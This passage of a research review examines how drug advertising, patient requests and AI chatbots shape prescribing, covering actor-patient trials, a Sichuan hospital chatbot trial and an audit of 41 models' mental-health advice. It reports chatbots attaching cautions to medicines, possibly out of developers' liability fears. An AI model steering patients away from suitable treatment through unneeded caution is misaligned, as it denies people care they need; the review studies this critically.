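| Alpert and colleagues | Drugs for five conditions | Prescriptions for all advertised drugs, from views | 0.54 |
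| Alpert and colleagues | Drugs for five conditions | The same, converted to spending | 0.14 to 0.23 |

A defensible range for a whole class of drugs is about 0.02 to 0.2. The low end suits short-lived changes in advertising for a class that many people already take, and the high end suits changes that last for years. Doubling the advertising for a class would raise its use by about 1% to 15%. For a single brand's own advertising, 0.02 to 0.14 covers most of the estimates. The figure of 0.54 deserves less weight because it implies such a strong response to so few extra commercials, and because the border study with the same measure found a far smaller effect.

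### Whether the extra treatment helped

These elasticities don't measure whether the additional patients were better off. Alpert told Knowledge at Wharton that the Medicare study could not fully separate appropriate from inappropriate use. For statins, Alpert and coauthors estimated that each additional advertisement viewed led to $106 of extra lifetime drug spending and $126 of health benefits. The margin is thin partly because poor adherence among new patients cut the benefit by 38%. Sinkinson and Starc also judged statin advertising worthwhile, but statins are among the most cost-effective drugs available, so the same calculation for a typical advertised drug could easily show a loss.

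Shapiro's second study is the most direct attempt to measure a benefit. It links antidepressant advertising to the attendance records of insured workers, again comparing the two sides of market borders. A 10% increase in advertising led to 0.3% more new prescriptions, which cost about $32 million, and the reduction in missed work that followed was worth about $770 million. The study found no increase in side effects or abandoned treatment. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes in its summary that the data would miss milder side effects, such as headaches, that patients don't report to a doctor.

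The $770 million seems too large to be an effect of the drugs. It is about $24 in wages for every dollar spent on extra prescriptions. At roughly $60 each, a prescription would have to save around $1,400 in wages, or nearly two weeks' pay for a typical American worker at the time. In a comment on Econlib, an economics website, Shapiro wrote that the drug need not account for the entire effect and that therapy might explain some of it. But the published paper found no effect on visits to therapists.

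Chance could account for much of the excess. The standard error in Shapiro's *Online Appendix* implies a 95% confidence interval for the benefit of about $110 million to $1.4 billion. At the bottom of that interval, each prescription would save about a day and a half of pay, a saving that is much easier to believe and would still exceed the cost of the drug.

The appendix also includes a test using statin advertising, which should not reduce absence because high cholesterol does not keep people off work. The estimated effect is close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out one as large as that for antidepressants. The evidence therefore suggests that antidepressant advertising benefits workers with depression, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. This evidence does not cover people without jobs or insurance, who might respond to advertising differently.

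Tegaserod shows that advertising can also increase use of a drug with little benefit and serious risks. Its maker spent $314 million on consumer advertising up to 2006. In short trials, about 17 patients had to take the drug for one patient's symptoms to improve somewhat, which may be why the jump in Canadian prescriptions faded. The maker later withdrew the drug in both countries because of concerns about its effects on the heart. Law and colleagues did not count heart problems among the extra patients, so the scale of any harm is unknown, but most of those patients took on the risk while being unlikely to benefit.

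## What doctors do when a patient asks for a drug

The advertising studies link commercials to sales but don't examine the conversation between patient and doctor. Doctors and insurers might filter out the effects of an AI assistant's leanings. If both approved only what the patient needed, a leaning would change little beyond what people asked for. Researchers have tested how well doctors filter requests by sending actors to their offices and by showing them filmed patients.

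### Actors who asked about antidepressants

In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors had agreed to see two actors over the following months but did not know when they would come. In half of the visits, the actor played a 48-year-old woman with wrist pain and major depression. Her mood had worsened for a month, and she had little energy or appetite. In the other half, the actor played a 45-year-old woman with back pain and adjustment disorder, a milder and usually temporary reaction to a stressful event. She had accepted a layoff and now felt tired and slept badly a few nights a week.

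A follow-up paper, *Exploring and Validating Patient Concerns* (Epstein, Shields and colleagues, 2007), gives the scripts for the actors' requests, which were gentle. About a third of the actors said they had seen a television advertisement for the antidepressant Paxil and wondered whether it might help. Another third said they had watched a programme about depression and wondered whether "a medicine" might help. The rest described their symptoms and did not ask for a drug. The table gives the share of visits in which the doctor prescribed an antidepressant.

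| Condition | Asked about Paxil | Asked about medicine in general | Asked for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% of 51 visits | 76% of 50 visits | 31% of 48 visits |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% of 49 visits | 39% of 49 visits | 10% of 51 visits |

Asking for a drug raised the prescribing rate by 22 to 45 percentage points. Each group had only about 50 visits, so any one rate could be off by up to 14 points. The evidence that asking raises the rate is therefore stronger than the evidence about which of the two kinds of request raises it more.

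For the patients with major depression, asking led to better care. Kravitz and colleagues defined minimally acceptable care as any combination of an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up within two weeks. Doctors offered it to 56% of the depressed patients who asked for nothing, 90% of those who asked about Paxil and 98% of those who asked about medicine in general. Asking also seems to have drawn doctors' attention to depression in patients who had come in with a sore wrist. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) reports that doctors were more likely to evaluate patients thoroughly, and to screen them for suicidal impulses, after a general request.

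The extra prescriptions for adjustment disorder are much harder to defend. Kravitz said in NIH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005) that no evidence supported antidepressants for this condition, and called such prescribing "at the margin of clinical appropriateness". Asking about Paxil raised the prescribing rate for adjustment disorder from 10% to 55%. The doctors did take the diagnosis into account, prescribing less for adjustment disorder overall, but they granted many requests that strict screening would have stopped.

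Patients' requests may have had less effect when the doctor listened carefully. Epstein and colleagues scored recordings of the visits by how far the doctor explored and acknowledged the patient's concerns. In the third of visits with the lowest scores, doctors prescribed to 48% of adjustment disorder patients who made a request and to none who did not. In the other visits, they prescribed to 31% and 11%, a gap of 20 points rather than 48. The groups are small, and doctors who listen well may differ in other ways. Still, a request probably has more influence on what the doctor prescribes in a rushed appointment than in a long one.

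The increase in prescribing that comes from asking is more useful for estimating demand than the share of requests that doctors grant. Three-quarters of the depressed patients who asked about medicine got an antidepressant, but about three in ten would have got one without asking. ECRI's *When Doctors and Patients Disagree, Doctors' Ratings May Suffer* (2018) describes a study of more than 1,300 real visits to family doctors. Patients made at least one specific request in 68% of the visits, and doctors granted 85% of the requests. The 85% doesn't measure the effect of asking, because patients presumably ask mostly for things the doctor was likely to agree to.

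The trial has limits. It is more than 20 years old, all the actors were white women, and doctors suspected an actor in 13% of visits. The actors also posed as new patients. A family doctor who has known a patient for years might be less swayed by a request, or might find it harder to refuse.

### Naming a painkiller

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed films of patients to 192 primary care doctors in six US states and asked what they would prescribe. One patient had symptoms of sciatica, a nerve pain that runs from the back down the leg. Half of the doctors saw the patient ask for oxycodone, a strong opioid, and half saw the patient ask for something to help with the pain. Of the doctors who heard the request for oxycodone, 19.8% would have prescribed it, compared with 1% of the others. In a second film, about arthritis of the knee, 53% of doctors would have prescribed the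 anti-inflammatory drug Celebrex when the patient asked for it by name, compared with 24% when the patient did not.

These requests mostly changed which drug the patient would get. In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017), 66% of doctors who heard the oxycodone request would have prescribed some opioid, compared with 55% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Requests for oxycodone shifted doctors' choices from weaker opioids to stronger ones, and requests for Celebrex shifted them away from older anti-inflammatories.

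This need not conflict with the antidepressant trial, where requests had a large effect on whether patients got any drug, because the comparison groups differ. McKinlay's control patients had already asked for help with their pain, whereas Kravitz's had asked for nothing. The painkiller study therefore measures the effect of naming a drug when patients are already asking for treatment, while the antidepressant trial measures the effect of adding a request to a list of symptoms. An assistant could lead patients to name a drug or to ask for treatment at all, depending on whether it favours one drug or treatment in general.

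Oxycodone is also a difficult drug for a patient to request, since doctors have good reason to be wary of people who ask for it by name. Of the doctors who heard the request, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. Fischer and colleagues conclude that suspicious doctors were no less likely to prescribe oxycodone, since 2 of 23 would have done so, compared with 18 of the other 169. That comparison is misleading, because 20 of the 23 suspicious doctors had heard the request and most of the others had not. Among the doctors who had heard it, at most 2 of the 20 suspicious ones would have prescribed oxycodone, compared with at least 17 of the other 76, or 22%. Suspicion may well have stopped some prescriptions, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

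Doctors in the study only said what they would do, and none of them had to deal with the consequences. American doctors have also become more cautious with opioids since the study. The Celebrex result is probably a better guide to ordinary drugs.

### Which doctors give in

McKinlay and colleagues found no characteristic of the doctor or the practice that predicted who would agree to a request, but surveys of doctors point to some differences. In *When do doctors follow patients' orders?* (2014), doctors reported that patients' suggestions rarely influenced them, least of all in large practices, hospitals and medical schools. *Physician response to patient request for unnecessary care* found that many primary care doctors admitted giving in to such requests, and that doctors in one- or two-person practices and those who dealt with drug company representatives did so more often. In a trial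 in Sichuan, China, where patients consulted a chatbot before the visit, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger effects among heavier prescribers and doctors receptive to patients' input.

The experiments deserve more weight than doctors' own accounts of how often patients sway them, because a doctor who prescribes Paxil after a patient mentions it may believe that the symptoms alone led to the prescription. Showing that the patient's remark made a difference requires a comparison with an identical patient who didn't mention the drug.

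### A question that reduced prescribing

A patient's question can also make a doctor less likely to prescribe a drug. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, sent pairs of simulated patients with the same flu-like symptoms to the same doctors in China. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, while the other only described the symptoms. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the patients who asked the question and told them more about side effects, although the interaction between doctor and patient was worse in other respects.

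Currie and colleagues concluded that antibiotic overuse in China was caused largely by doctors and hospitals rather than by patients' demands. Hospitals there relied heavily on income from drug sales, which gave doctors a reason to prescribe antibiotics that patients had not asked for. In that setting, the patient's question acted as a check on the doctor, whereas the objection assumes that doctors filter patients' requests.

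An assistant that told users antibiotics don't work against viruses might reduce prescribing in the same way, and most of those users would be better off. Similar caution about statins or antidepressants could lead people to miss treatment they need.

### What insurers block

An American insurer's list of covered drugs, or formulary, usually has several tiers. Patients pay the lowest co-payment, their share of the price, for cheap generics and a higher one for brand-name drugs. For some drugs, the insurer also requires advance approval or asks the patient to try something cheaper first.

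Suppose a plan charges $10 a month for a generic antidepressant and $60 for a brand, and a patient asks for the brand. The $50 difference gives her and her doctor a good reason to choose the generic, but no reason to forgo treatment, since she can still get the generic for $10 with a prescription. The formulary changes which drug she takes but has little effect on whether she takes one. It would therefore reduce the effect of an assistant's leaning toward a brand much more than the effect of a leaning toward antidepressants in general.

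This argument rests mainly on how formularies work, and direct evidence for it is thin. The Medicare study is consistent with it, because advertising there raised prescriptions for unadvertised generics but had little effect on those for unadvertised brands. The survey in *When do doctors follow patients' orders?* found that formularies did not affect whether doctors followed patients' suggestions, as one would expect if the lists mainly redirect requests. Doctors can also redirect requests. According to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, a third of the adjustment disorder patients who asked doctors in Kravitz's study about Paxil and received an antidepressant got a different one.

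The argument fails where a drug class has no inexpensive option. A plan that refuses to cover the newer weight-loss drugs keeps people from treatment unless they can pay for it themselves. Co-payments also deter some patients from taking even inexpensive drugs. And a formulary doesn't protect against an assistant's leaning away from treatment, because an insurer can't make people fill prescriptions that the assistant has talked them out of.

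### When the suggestion comes from an AI

The actors in the American trials cited television or a spouse's leftover pills. Doctors might react differently to a patient who says ChatGPT suggested the drug, and two registered experiments should help show whether they do. The results of both appear to be unpublished so far.

Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, planned 500 visits by actors to hospital outpatient clinics during 2026, for common conditions such as high blood pressure, prediabetes and osteoporosis. The actor presents an AI's suggestions, some sound and some controversial, before the doctor's initial consultation in 200 visits, afterwards in 200, and not at all in 100. The main outcome is how closely the doctor's plan matches the AI's.

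The other experiment took place in online consultations and was due to end in February. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) describes a plan to recruit between 288 and 960 doctors, with an AI program playing the patient. The patient's opening message contains a diagnosis from an AI, a diagnosis from a friend of a friend, or neither. Including the friend lets researchers separate doctors' reaction to AI from their reaction to any outside suggestion, which Miao and Wang's design cannot do. However, the experiment's main outcome is whether doctors reach the right diagnosis and plan, so it may show little about how they choose between two reasonable treatments.

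The timing that Miao and Wang vary could matter a good deal. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. But doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own view. The doctors in the study saw the answer directly, but hearing an assistant's suggestion from a patient at the start of an appointment may have a similar effect. The doctors' steady accuracy is also only partly reassuring, because an assistant can lean towards a drug without making an error that a doctor could catch.

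Some doctors may instead resist advice because it came from AI. Monash University's *Revealed* reports experiments in which financial and travel advisers often felt offended when clients sought a second opinion from AI, and were less motivated to work with them. The experiments did not include doctors, who may be more used to patients looking things up. Patients who expect a bad reaction can ask about the drug without mentioning the assistant, and the doctor would then have no reason to treat the request differently.

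## A Chinese hospital that gave patients a chatbot before the visit

In a trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered a chatbot to about a third of the patients who booked online, randomly chosen, before their visit. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines and freely recommended tests, and the patients who were offered it received fewer prescriptions and more tests. This is the most direct evidence yet that what a chatbot tells patients can change what doctors prescribe. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot's leaning caused the change, because the chatbot also helped patients prepare for the visit.

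### Two rounds of randomisation

The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. Patients at the hospital book a specialist without going through a family doctor, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. The patients were 45 years old on average, and 44% were farmers.

The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Each adult who booked online with an exposed doctor had a 50% chance of receiving a link to the chatbot. Nobody who booked with an unexposed doctor received one. Excluding missed appointments, the exposed doctors had 11,666 visits, 5,828 with patients who had received the link and 5,838 with patients who had not. The unexposed doctors had 6,010 visits.

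Comparing patients of the same doctors who did and didn't get the link shows the effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing patients without the link across the two groups of doctors shows whether seeing chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients.

A startup adapted the chatbot from a general-purpose language model, which the paper does not name. Patients received the link as soon as they booked, on average about a day before the visit, with a message from the hospital encouraging them to use the chatbot. Patients used it before 998 visits, or 17.1% of the visits for which a link was sent. Younger patients, men, employees and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

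### What the chatbot told patients

Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and four in five conversations were one message and one reply. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reply recommended the treatment or test and whether it included any caution. A clean recommendation is one without any caution.

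| Topic | Replies that raised it | Clean recommendation | Recommended with a caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary medicines | 58.9% | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |

The last four columns are shares of the replies that raised the topic. Cautions came with 69.7% of mentions of ordinary medicines, 90.8% of mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 87.6% of mentions of antibiotics.

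Chen and colleagues describe this advice as steering patients away from medication. This fits the advice on traditional medicine and antibiotics, but it fits the advice on ordinary medicines less well. The chatbot recommended ordinary medicines in 63% of mentions, usually with a caution, and gave a caution without a recommendation in only a quarter.

Some of the cautions would not discourage a prescription. The classifier counted warnings against self-medication, such as "Self-use of antibiotics is not recommended". A patient who follows that advice will see a doctor before taking antibiotics, and these patients were already about to see one.

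The gap between medicines and tests also doesn't prove bias. Drugs have side effects and interact with one another, while a blood count carries almost no risk, so a careful doctor would give more cautions about drugs too. The study didn't have doctors answer the same questions, so it can't show how much the chatbot's advice differed from theirs.

### The same questions put to six other models

To test whether other models showed the same pattern, the researchers sent 957 opening messages from patients to six of them: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus. Each model answered once when instructed to act as a hospital's pre-visit assistant and once when instructed to act as a medical consultant.

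All six made clean recommendations in 92% to 99% of their mentions of tests, but in 10% to 56% of their mentions of medicines. The hospital's chatbot was closest to GPT-5.5.

Part of this range comes from how the classifier treated certain phrases. GPT-4o, which recommended medicines cleanly more than half the time, often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something. The classifier counted that wording as a clean recommendation, although it leaves the decision to the doctor.

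Random variation is a smaller problem. When the researchers ran 100 messages through the whole process twice, roughly 10% of the classifications changed, and they advise against treating smaller differences between models as meaningful. That seems too strict, because changes in opposite directions would mostly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of replies. The gap between 10% and 56% is too large to be noise by either standard.

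Chen and colleagues argue that the models would differ less if they neutrally reflected the medical evidence, so the differences must come from design choices. But models also differ in their training text and ability, which could affect how they discuss drugs without any developer intending it. Whatever the cause, whether a patient is warned about a drug could depend on which assistant they use.

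### What changed at the visit

Among patients without the link, 88.8% of visits ended in a prescription. Offering the chatbot lowered this by 4.6 percentage points, which is more than seven times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The paper's baseline of 87% is the average across patients with and without the link.

| Outcome | Average across both groups | Effect of the offer, in points | 95% confidence interval | Estimated effect among users, in points |
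|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −5.8 to −3.4 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −3.6 to −0.8 | −12.9 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −2.7 to −0.3 | −8.9 |
| Opioids | 3% | −0.4 | −1.0 to +0.2 | −2.5 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +1.1 to +4.3 | +16.1 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −2.6 to +0.2 | −7.0 |

Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan a visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, though both estimates are imprecise. Total spending averaged 206 yuan and did not change detectably, but the data are compatible with a rise or fall of up to about 7%.

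Fewer prescriptions for traditional medicine and antibiotics would explain only 3.7 points of the 4.6-point fall in prescribing, even if every patient who went without one of them received no other drug. Many of those patients presumably did receive another drug, so much of the fall was probably in ordinary medicines, which the chatbot recommended more often than not. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that each effect matches the direction of the advice.

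The researchers also repeated the analysis using only each patient's first visit during the trial. Prescribing fell by 3.7 points from an average of 81%, and testing rose by 3.6 points from 28%. However, the 81% is inconsistent with the 88.8% for all visits. Together they imply that more than 100% of repeat visits by patients without the link ended in a prescription, even allowing for rounding. One of the averages may be wrong or use a different definition. The discrepancy is only a few points and is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, but the researchers should resolve it.

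### From the offer to the effect among users

The 4.6 points are an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered something, counting those who did not use it. Since 83% of the patients with a link never opened the chatbot, the effect among users must be larger if the chatbot itself was responsible. The two are related as follows:

effect of the offer = (share who used it × effect among users) + (share who did not × effect on non-users)

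If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the second term is zero and the effect among users is 4.6 divided by 0.171, or about 27 points. The paper gets the same figure from an instrumental-variable regression, the method Sinkinson and Starc used with political advertising. The 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 34 points.

The offer may have affected non-users, though. The trial's registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen 2025), describes encouraging patients who got the link to learn about their conditions before the visit, and some may have searched the web or used a different assistant instead. If this encouragement alone lowered prescribing by one point among non-users, the effect among users would be 22 points, not 27.

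The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who opens such a link. The other 83% were older and less often employed, and might have responded differently to the same advice.

Even for the users, 27 points is a very large effect for what was usually a single exchange. The estimate for traditional Chinese medicine gives another reason for doubt, because the estimated 12.9-point fall in prescribing is larger than the chatbot's cautions could have caused. The chatbot mentioned traditional medicine in 11% of its replies and attached a caution to nine-tenths of those mentions, so at most about 12% of users' visits followed such a caution. Even a 12-point fall would require that all of those patients had been about to receive traditional medicine and that every caution worked.

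The confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from about 5 to 21 points. But for the cautions alone to cause even a 5-point fall, more than a third of them would have to have prevented a prescription, and fewer than one in five visits to the hospital normally leads to a prescription for traditional medicine. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the chatbot may have reduced the use of traditional medicine in another way, such as by persuading patients that they needed no treatment.

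### Which doctors changed what they did

The offer had a much larger effect among doctors who said that patients' outside medical knowledge was very helpful. It lowered their prescribing by about 10 points and raised their testing by about 9. Among the other doctors, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed.

A similar comparison grouped doctors by whether they strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations. Prescribing fell by about 3 points among those who did and by about 7 among the others. The paper describes the effects as largely absent in the first group, but a fall of 3 points is about two-thirds of the overall effect.

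The researchers asked doctors about these attitudes after the trial, and a month of meeting well-prepared patients could have changed some of their answers. Prescribing records from before the trial avoid this problem. Doctors who had prescribed more traditional medicine than was typical in their department cut it by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the others. For antibiotics, the cuts were 2.2 and 0.3 points. But heavier prescribers had more prescriptions to cut, so an equal percentage reduction would be larger in points for them.

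Doctors' salaries and bonuses at this hospital were not tied to drug sales, so prescribing less did not reduce their pay. Doctors who profit from the drugs they prescribe might be more resistant to prescribing less.

Doctors may instead have ordered the extra tests to protect themselves in case of a dispute, because patients were questioning them more. Chen and colleagues think it more likely that doctors were accommodating patients' requests, because the increase was concentrated among doctors who welcomed patients' input. They cannot separate the two explanations directly with their data.

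### Other patients and later visits

Patients without the link received similar treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing chatbot users. The difference between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared as soon as the trial ended. Doctors therefore seem to have responded to individual patients rather than changed their general habits.

But the exposed doctors saw few chatbot users. Half of their online bookings came with a link to the chatbot, and patients used it in 17.1% of those cases, or about one online booking in twelve. Including walk-ins, which made up a third of visits, the figure was closer to one in 17. Doctors might well change their habits if a third of their patients arrived with similar advice.

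The researchers followed the same patients from October to December 2025, when the links no longer worked. Patients who had received a link were no less likely than the others to get a prescription, but their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. This result is only marginally significant, and it would imply an increase of about 9 points among those who had used the chatbot, months after a brief conversation. Chance is a reasonable explanation, though some patients may also have gone on to use other assistants.

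### Satisfaction and compliance

According to the abstract, access to the chatbot reduced patients' satisfaction and compliance. The evidence for this is weak because only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the link were somewhat less likely to answer than those without it.

Among those who answered, 83.3% of patients with the link were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics and their doctors. Patients with the link were also less likely to intend to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90% of those without it), and the adjusted difference of 4.1 points was statistically significant.

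Hospital records show that patients with the link were as likely as the others to attend the appointment, buy the medicines their doctor prescribed and complete the tests. The fall in drug use therefore seems to have come from fewer prescriptions, not from patients leaving them unfilled.

Of the users who answered the survey, 84% rated the chatbot very helpful, and 81% said they had told the doctor about it. Exposed doctors were more likely than unexposed ones to say that their patients described symptoms very clearly (24.8% against 19.4%), and less likely to call them very compliant. Only 171 doctors responded, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

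### Leaning or better preparation

The trial compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it measured the combined effect of everything the chatbot did. The chatbot asked patients to describe their symptoms in detail, explained what might be wrong, and warned them about medicines. A clearer account of symptoms may help the doctor see which test would settle the diagnosis and that no drug is needed yet. A patient who learns that a cough will probably clear up may stop wanting medicine for it. Either effect could reduce prescribing even if the chatbot had no leaning.

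A better test would give every patient a chatbot and randomise how cautiously it talked about medicines. If patients with the more cautious version received fewer prescriptions, the chatbot's leaning would be the likely cause. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) suggests that such a comparison is feasible on a large scale. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App and compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two versions of one designed to prepare patients for a visit. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But the study relied on clinicians' ratings of the conversations and a survey straight afterwards, and did not measure what doctors later prescribed.

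The Sichuan trial's registration described a study of whether language models could improve the quality of medical services. It listed many outcomes and did not predict the direction of any effect. This matters little for the main result on prescribing, which is too strong to have come from searching through many outcomes. The weaker results and the explanation call for more caution, because the researchers did not publicly commit to either in advance. The registration also listed visit length as a primary outcome, but the 2026 paper gives no estimate for it. An estimate might have shown whether preparation changed how the consultations went.

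### Why the chatbot was cautious about medicines

Chen and colleagues attribute the caution largely to developers' fear of legal liability. If a model recommends a drug that harms someone, its developer could face a claim, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. They acknowledge that protecting patients is also a reason. The liability explanation is plausible, but they infer it from developers' guidelines and the pattern of answers.

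Their main evidence is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its three goals is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", wording that OpenAI kept in the October 2025 version. Another goal is to prevent serious harm to users, which could produce the same caution. The rule on medical advice tells models to inform users without giving definitive advice, but it does not distinguish drugs from tests. Only a separate rule on mental health tells models to avoid recommending specific treatments or medication. It is also unclear whether the hospital's chatbot used an OpenAI model, and the startup may have added its own cautions.

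Anthropic's guidelines offer less support for the liability explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should offer frank information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". It also says that help which creates serious risks for Anthropic is undesirable, so the company still considers its own interests.

Evidence on disclaimers is mixed about whether fear of lawsuits explains why chatbots advise people to see a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits would have had little reason to let disclaimers disappear. Yet *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across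 Urgency Levels*, which used a broader definition, found a disclaimer or advice to seek care in 99% of answers. Advice to see a doctor may protect the developer, but it is often good medical advice too.

Other chatbots have recommended medicines too readily. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025), Si, Meng and colleagues ran 384 consultations between simulated patients and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. It prescribed unnecessary medicines in 57.8% of them and unnecessary tests in 91.9%. Under standardised conditions, ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all overprescribed more than human doctors did. The chatbots in both studies recommended tests freely, but how readily a chatbot recommends medicines may depend on whether it is preparing a patient for a doctor or acting as the doctor.

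### How far the result carries

The trial covered one hospital, where almost nine in ten visits ended in a prescription. Prescribing could fall much further than it could rise, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if an assistant leaned toward medicines. An assistant that discouraged drugs might also have less effect where doctors already prescribe sparingly, or where a family doctor has more than nine minutes to discuss the patient's concerns.

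The chatbot's advice may also have carried more authority with patients and doctors than advice from an ordinary assistant like ChatGPT, because the hospital itself sent the link. Few of these patients had much experience with AI, and people who consult an assistant every week might react less to any single answer.

Some patients without the link may have used other assistants. Doctors in the unexposed group guessed that 16% of their patients had consulted AI before the visit. If those assistants gave similar advice, the trial understates the difference between consulting an assistant and not consulting one.

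Chen and colleagues do not conclude that patients were better or worse off overall. China has long overused antibiotics, and the evidence for much traditional medicine is weak, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. But prescriptions for ordinary medicines almost certainly fell too, and some patients may have gone without a drug that would have helped them. The small drop in return visits is only marginally significant, and it could mean that patients recovered sooner or that they saw less reason to come back. The extra tests may have caught some illnesses early and wasted other patients' time and money. Judging the net effect would require knowing which prescriptions and tests were appropriate for each patient's diagnosis, which the trial did not assess.

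## An audit of the treatments that 41 models recommend

The Sichuan trial tested one chatbot at one hospital. To learn what assistants in general are likely to recommend, researchers need to put the same cases to many models. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) did this for mental health with 41 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For 11 of the 17 conditions, at least half of the answers mentioned the same drug. But the models mentioned some drugs far less often to patients than to clinicians, unless the patients asked about medication.

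### Nineteen cases, three ways of asking

Besides the 17 conditions, from insomnia to schizophrenia, the audit includes two situations that probably need no treatment: ordinary stress, and grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. The researchers wrote each of the 19 cases as a clinician, a caregiver and a patient might. For depression, the clinician gives the diagnosis and lists the symptoms in shorthand, the caregiver describes a wife who has been "really down" for about four months, and the patient sends a hurried message with missing apostrophes.

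Each case ended with one of five questions. One asked what the model would recommend, and the other four asked whether it would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. Every model answered all 285 combinations three times, which produced 35,055 answers. One of the audited models, GPT-5.6 Luna, then listed the treatments in each answer and judged whether the answer recommended them or advised against them. In a check of 200 answers, it agreed with human coders about what an answer advised against almost exactly as well as the coders agreed with one another.

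In a second test, 29 of the models scored a fixed list of options for each case as initial treatments. The lists included 139 psychiatric drugs, and scores ran from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (among the first to consider). The scores help check whether a model names a drug often only because the drug is common in its training text. Of the 621 options that came up in at least 5% of answers for a case, 537 had an average score above zero. The models therefore mostly recommended what they rated well, although the same training text could have influenced the ratings.

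### Why the audit has no answer key

Some audits can mark answers as right or wrong. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared 35 models' answers with 142 recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening and prevention. In mental health, experts often disagree about what suits a particular patient, so Flathers and colleagues did not set correct answers. The only exceptions were a few discredited treatments, such as lobotomy, which they put on the lists to anchor the bottom of the scale.

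The audit can show how often models name a treatment and how this varies with the model, the person asking and the question. Repeating it later could reveal drift. Because the audit has no answer key, it can't show whether patients would be better off following the advice. It also can't show whether the models favour drugs more than doctors do, because no doctors answered the same questions.

The audit also counts a drug as recommended even if the answer only mentions it neutrally or suggests it in case another drug fails. The rationale given is that someone who asks for options may take anything on the list as advice. Only about 4% of mentions were neutral, but conditional recommendations were common for some drugs.

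### How often the leading drug came up

For the median condition, the most-recommended drug appeared in 60% of answers, and 11 drugs appeared in at least 5%. Across conditions, the most-recommended drug appeared in between 21% and 91% of answers. Advice about therapy was more uniform, and the most-recommended therapy appeared in a median of 84% of answers.

These rates combine answers to the open question with answers to the question about medication, and weight clinicians, caregivers and patients equally. They probably overstate how often the public would hear about the leading drug, since many people ask open questions and few are clinicians.

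Still, agreement on this scale suggests that patients would often hear about the same drug whichever assistant they used. Competition between assistants would do little to offset a shared leaning. But the models may agree because the evidence favours the drug. Sertraline, for example, received an average score of +3.0 for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the highest possible.

### The drug that patients had to ask about

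Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant sold as Vyvanse, is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

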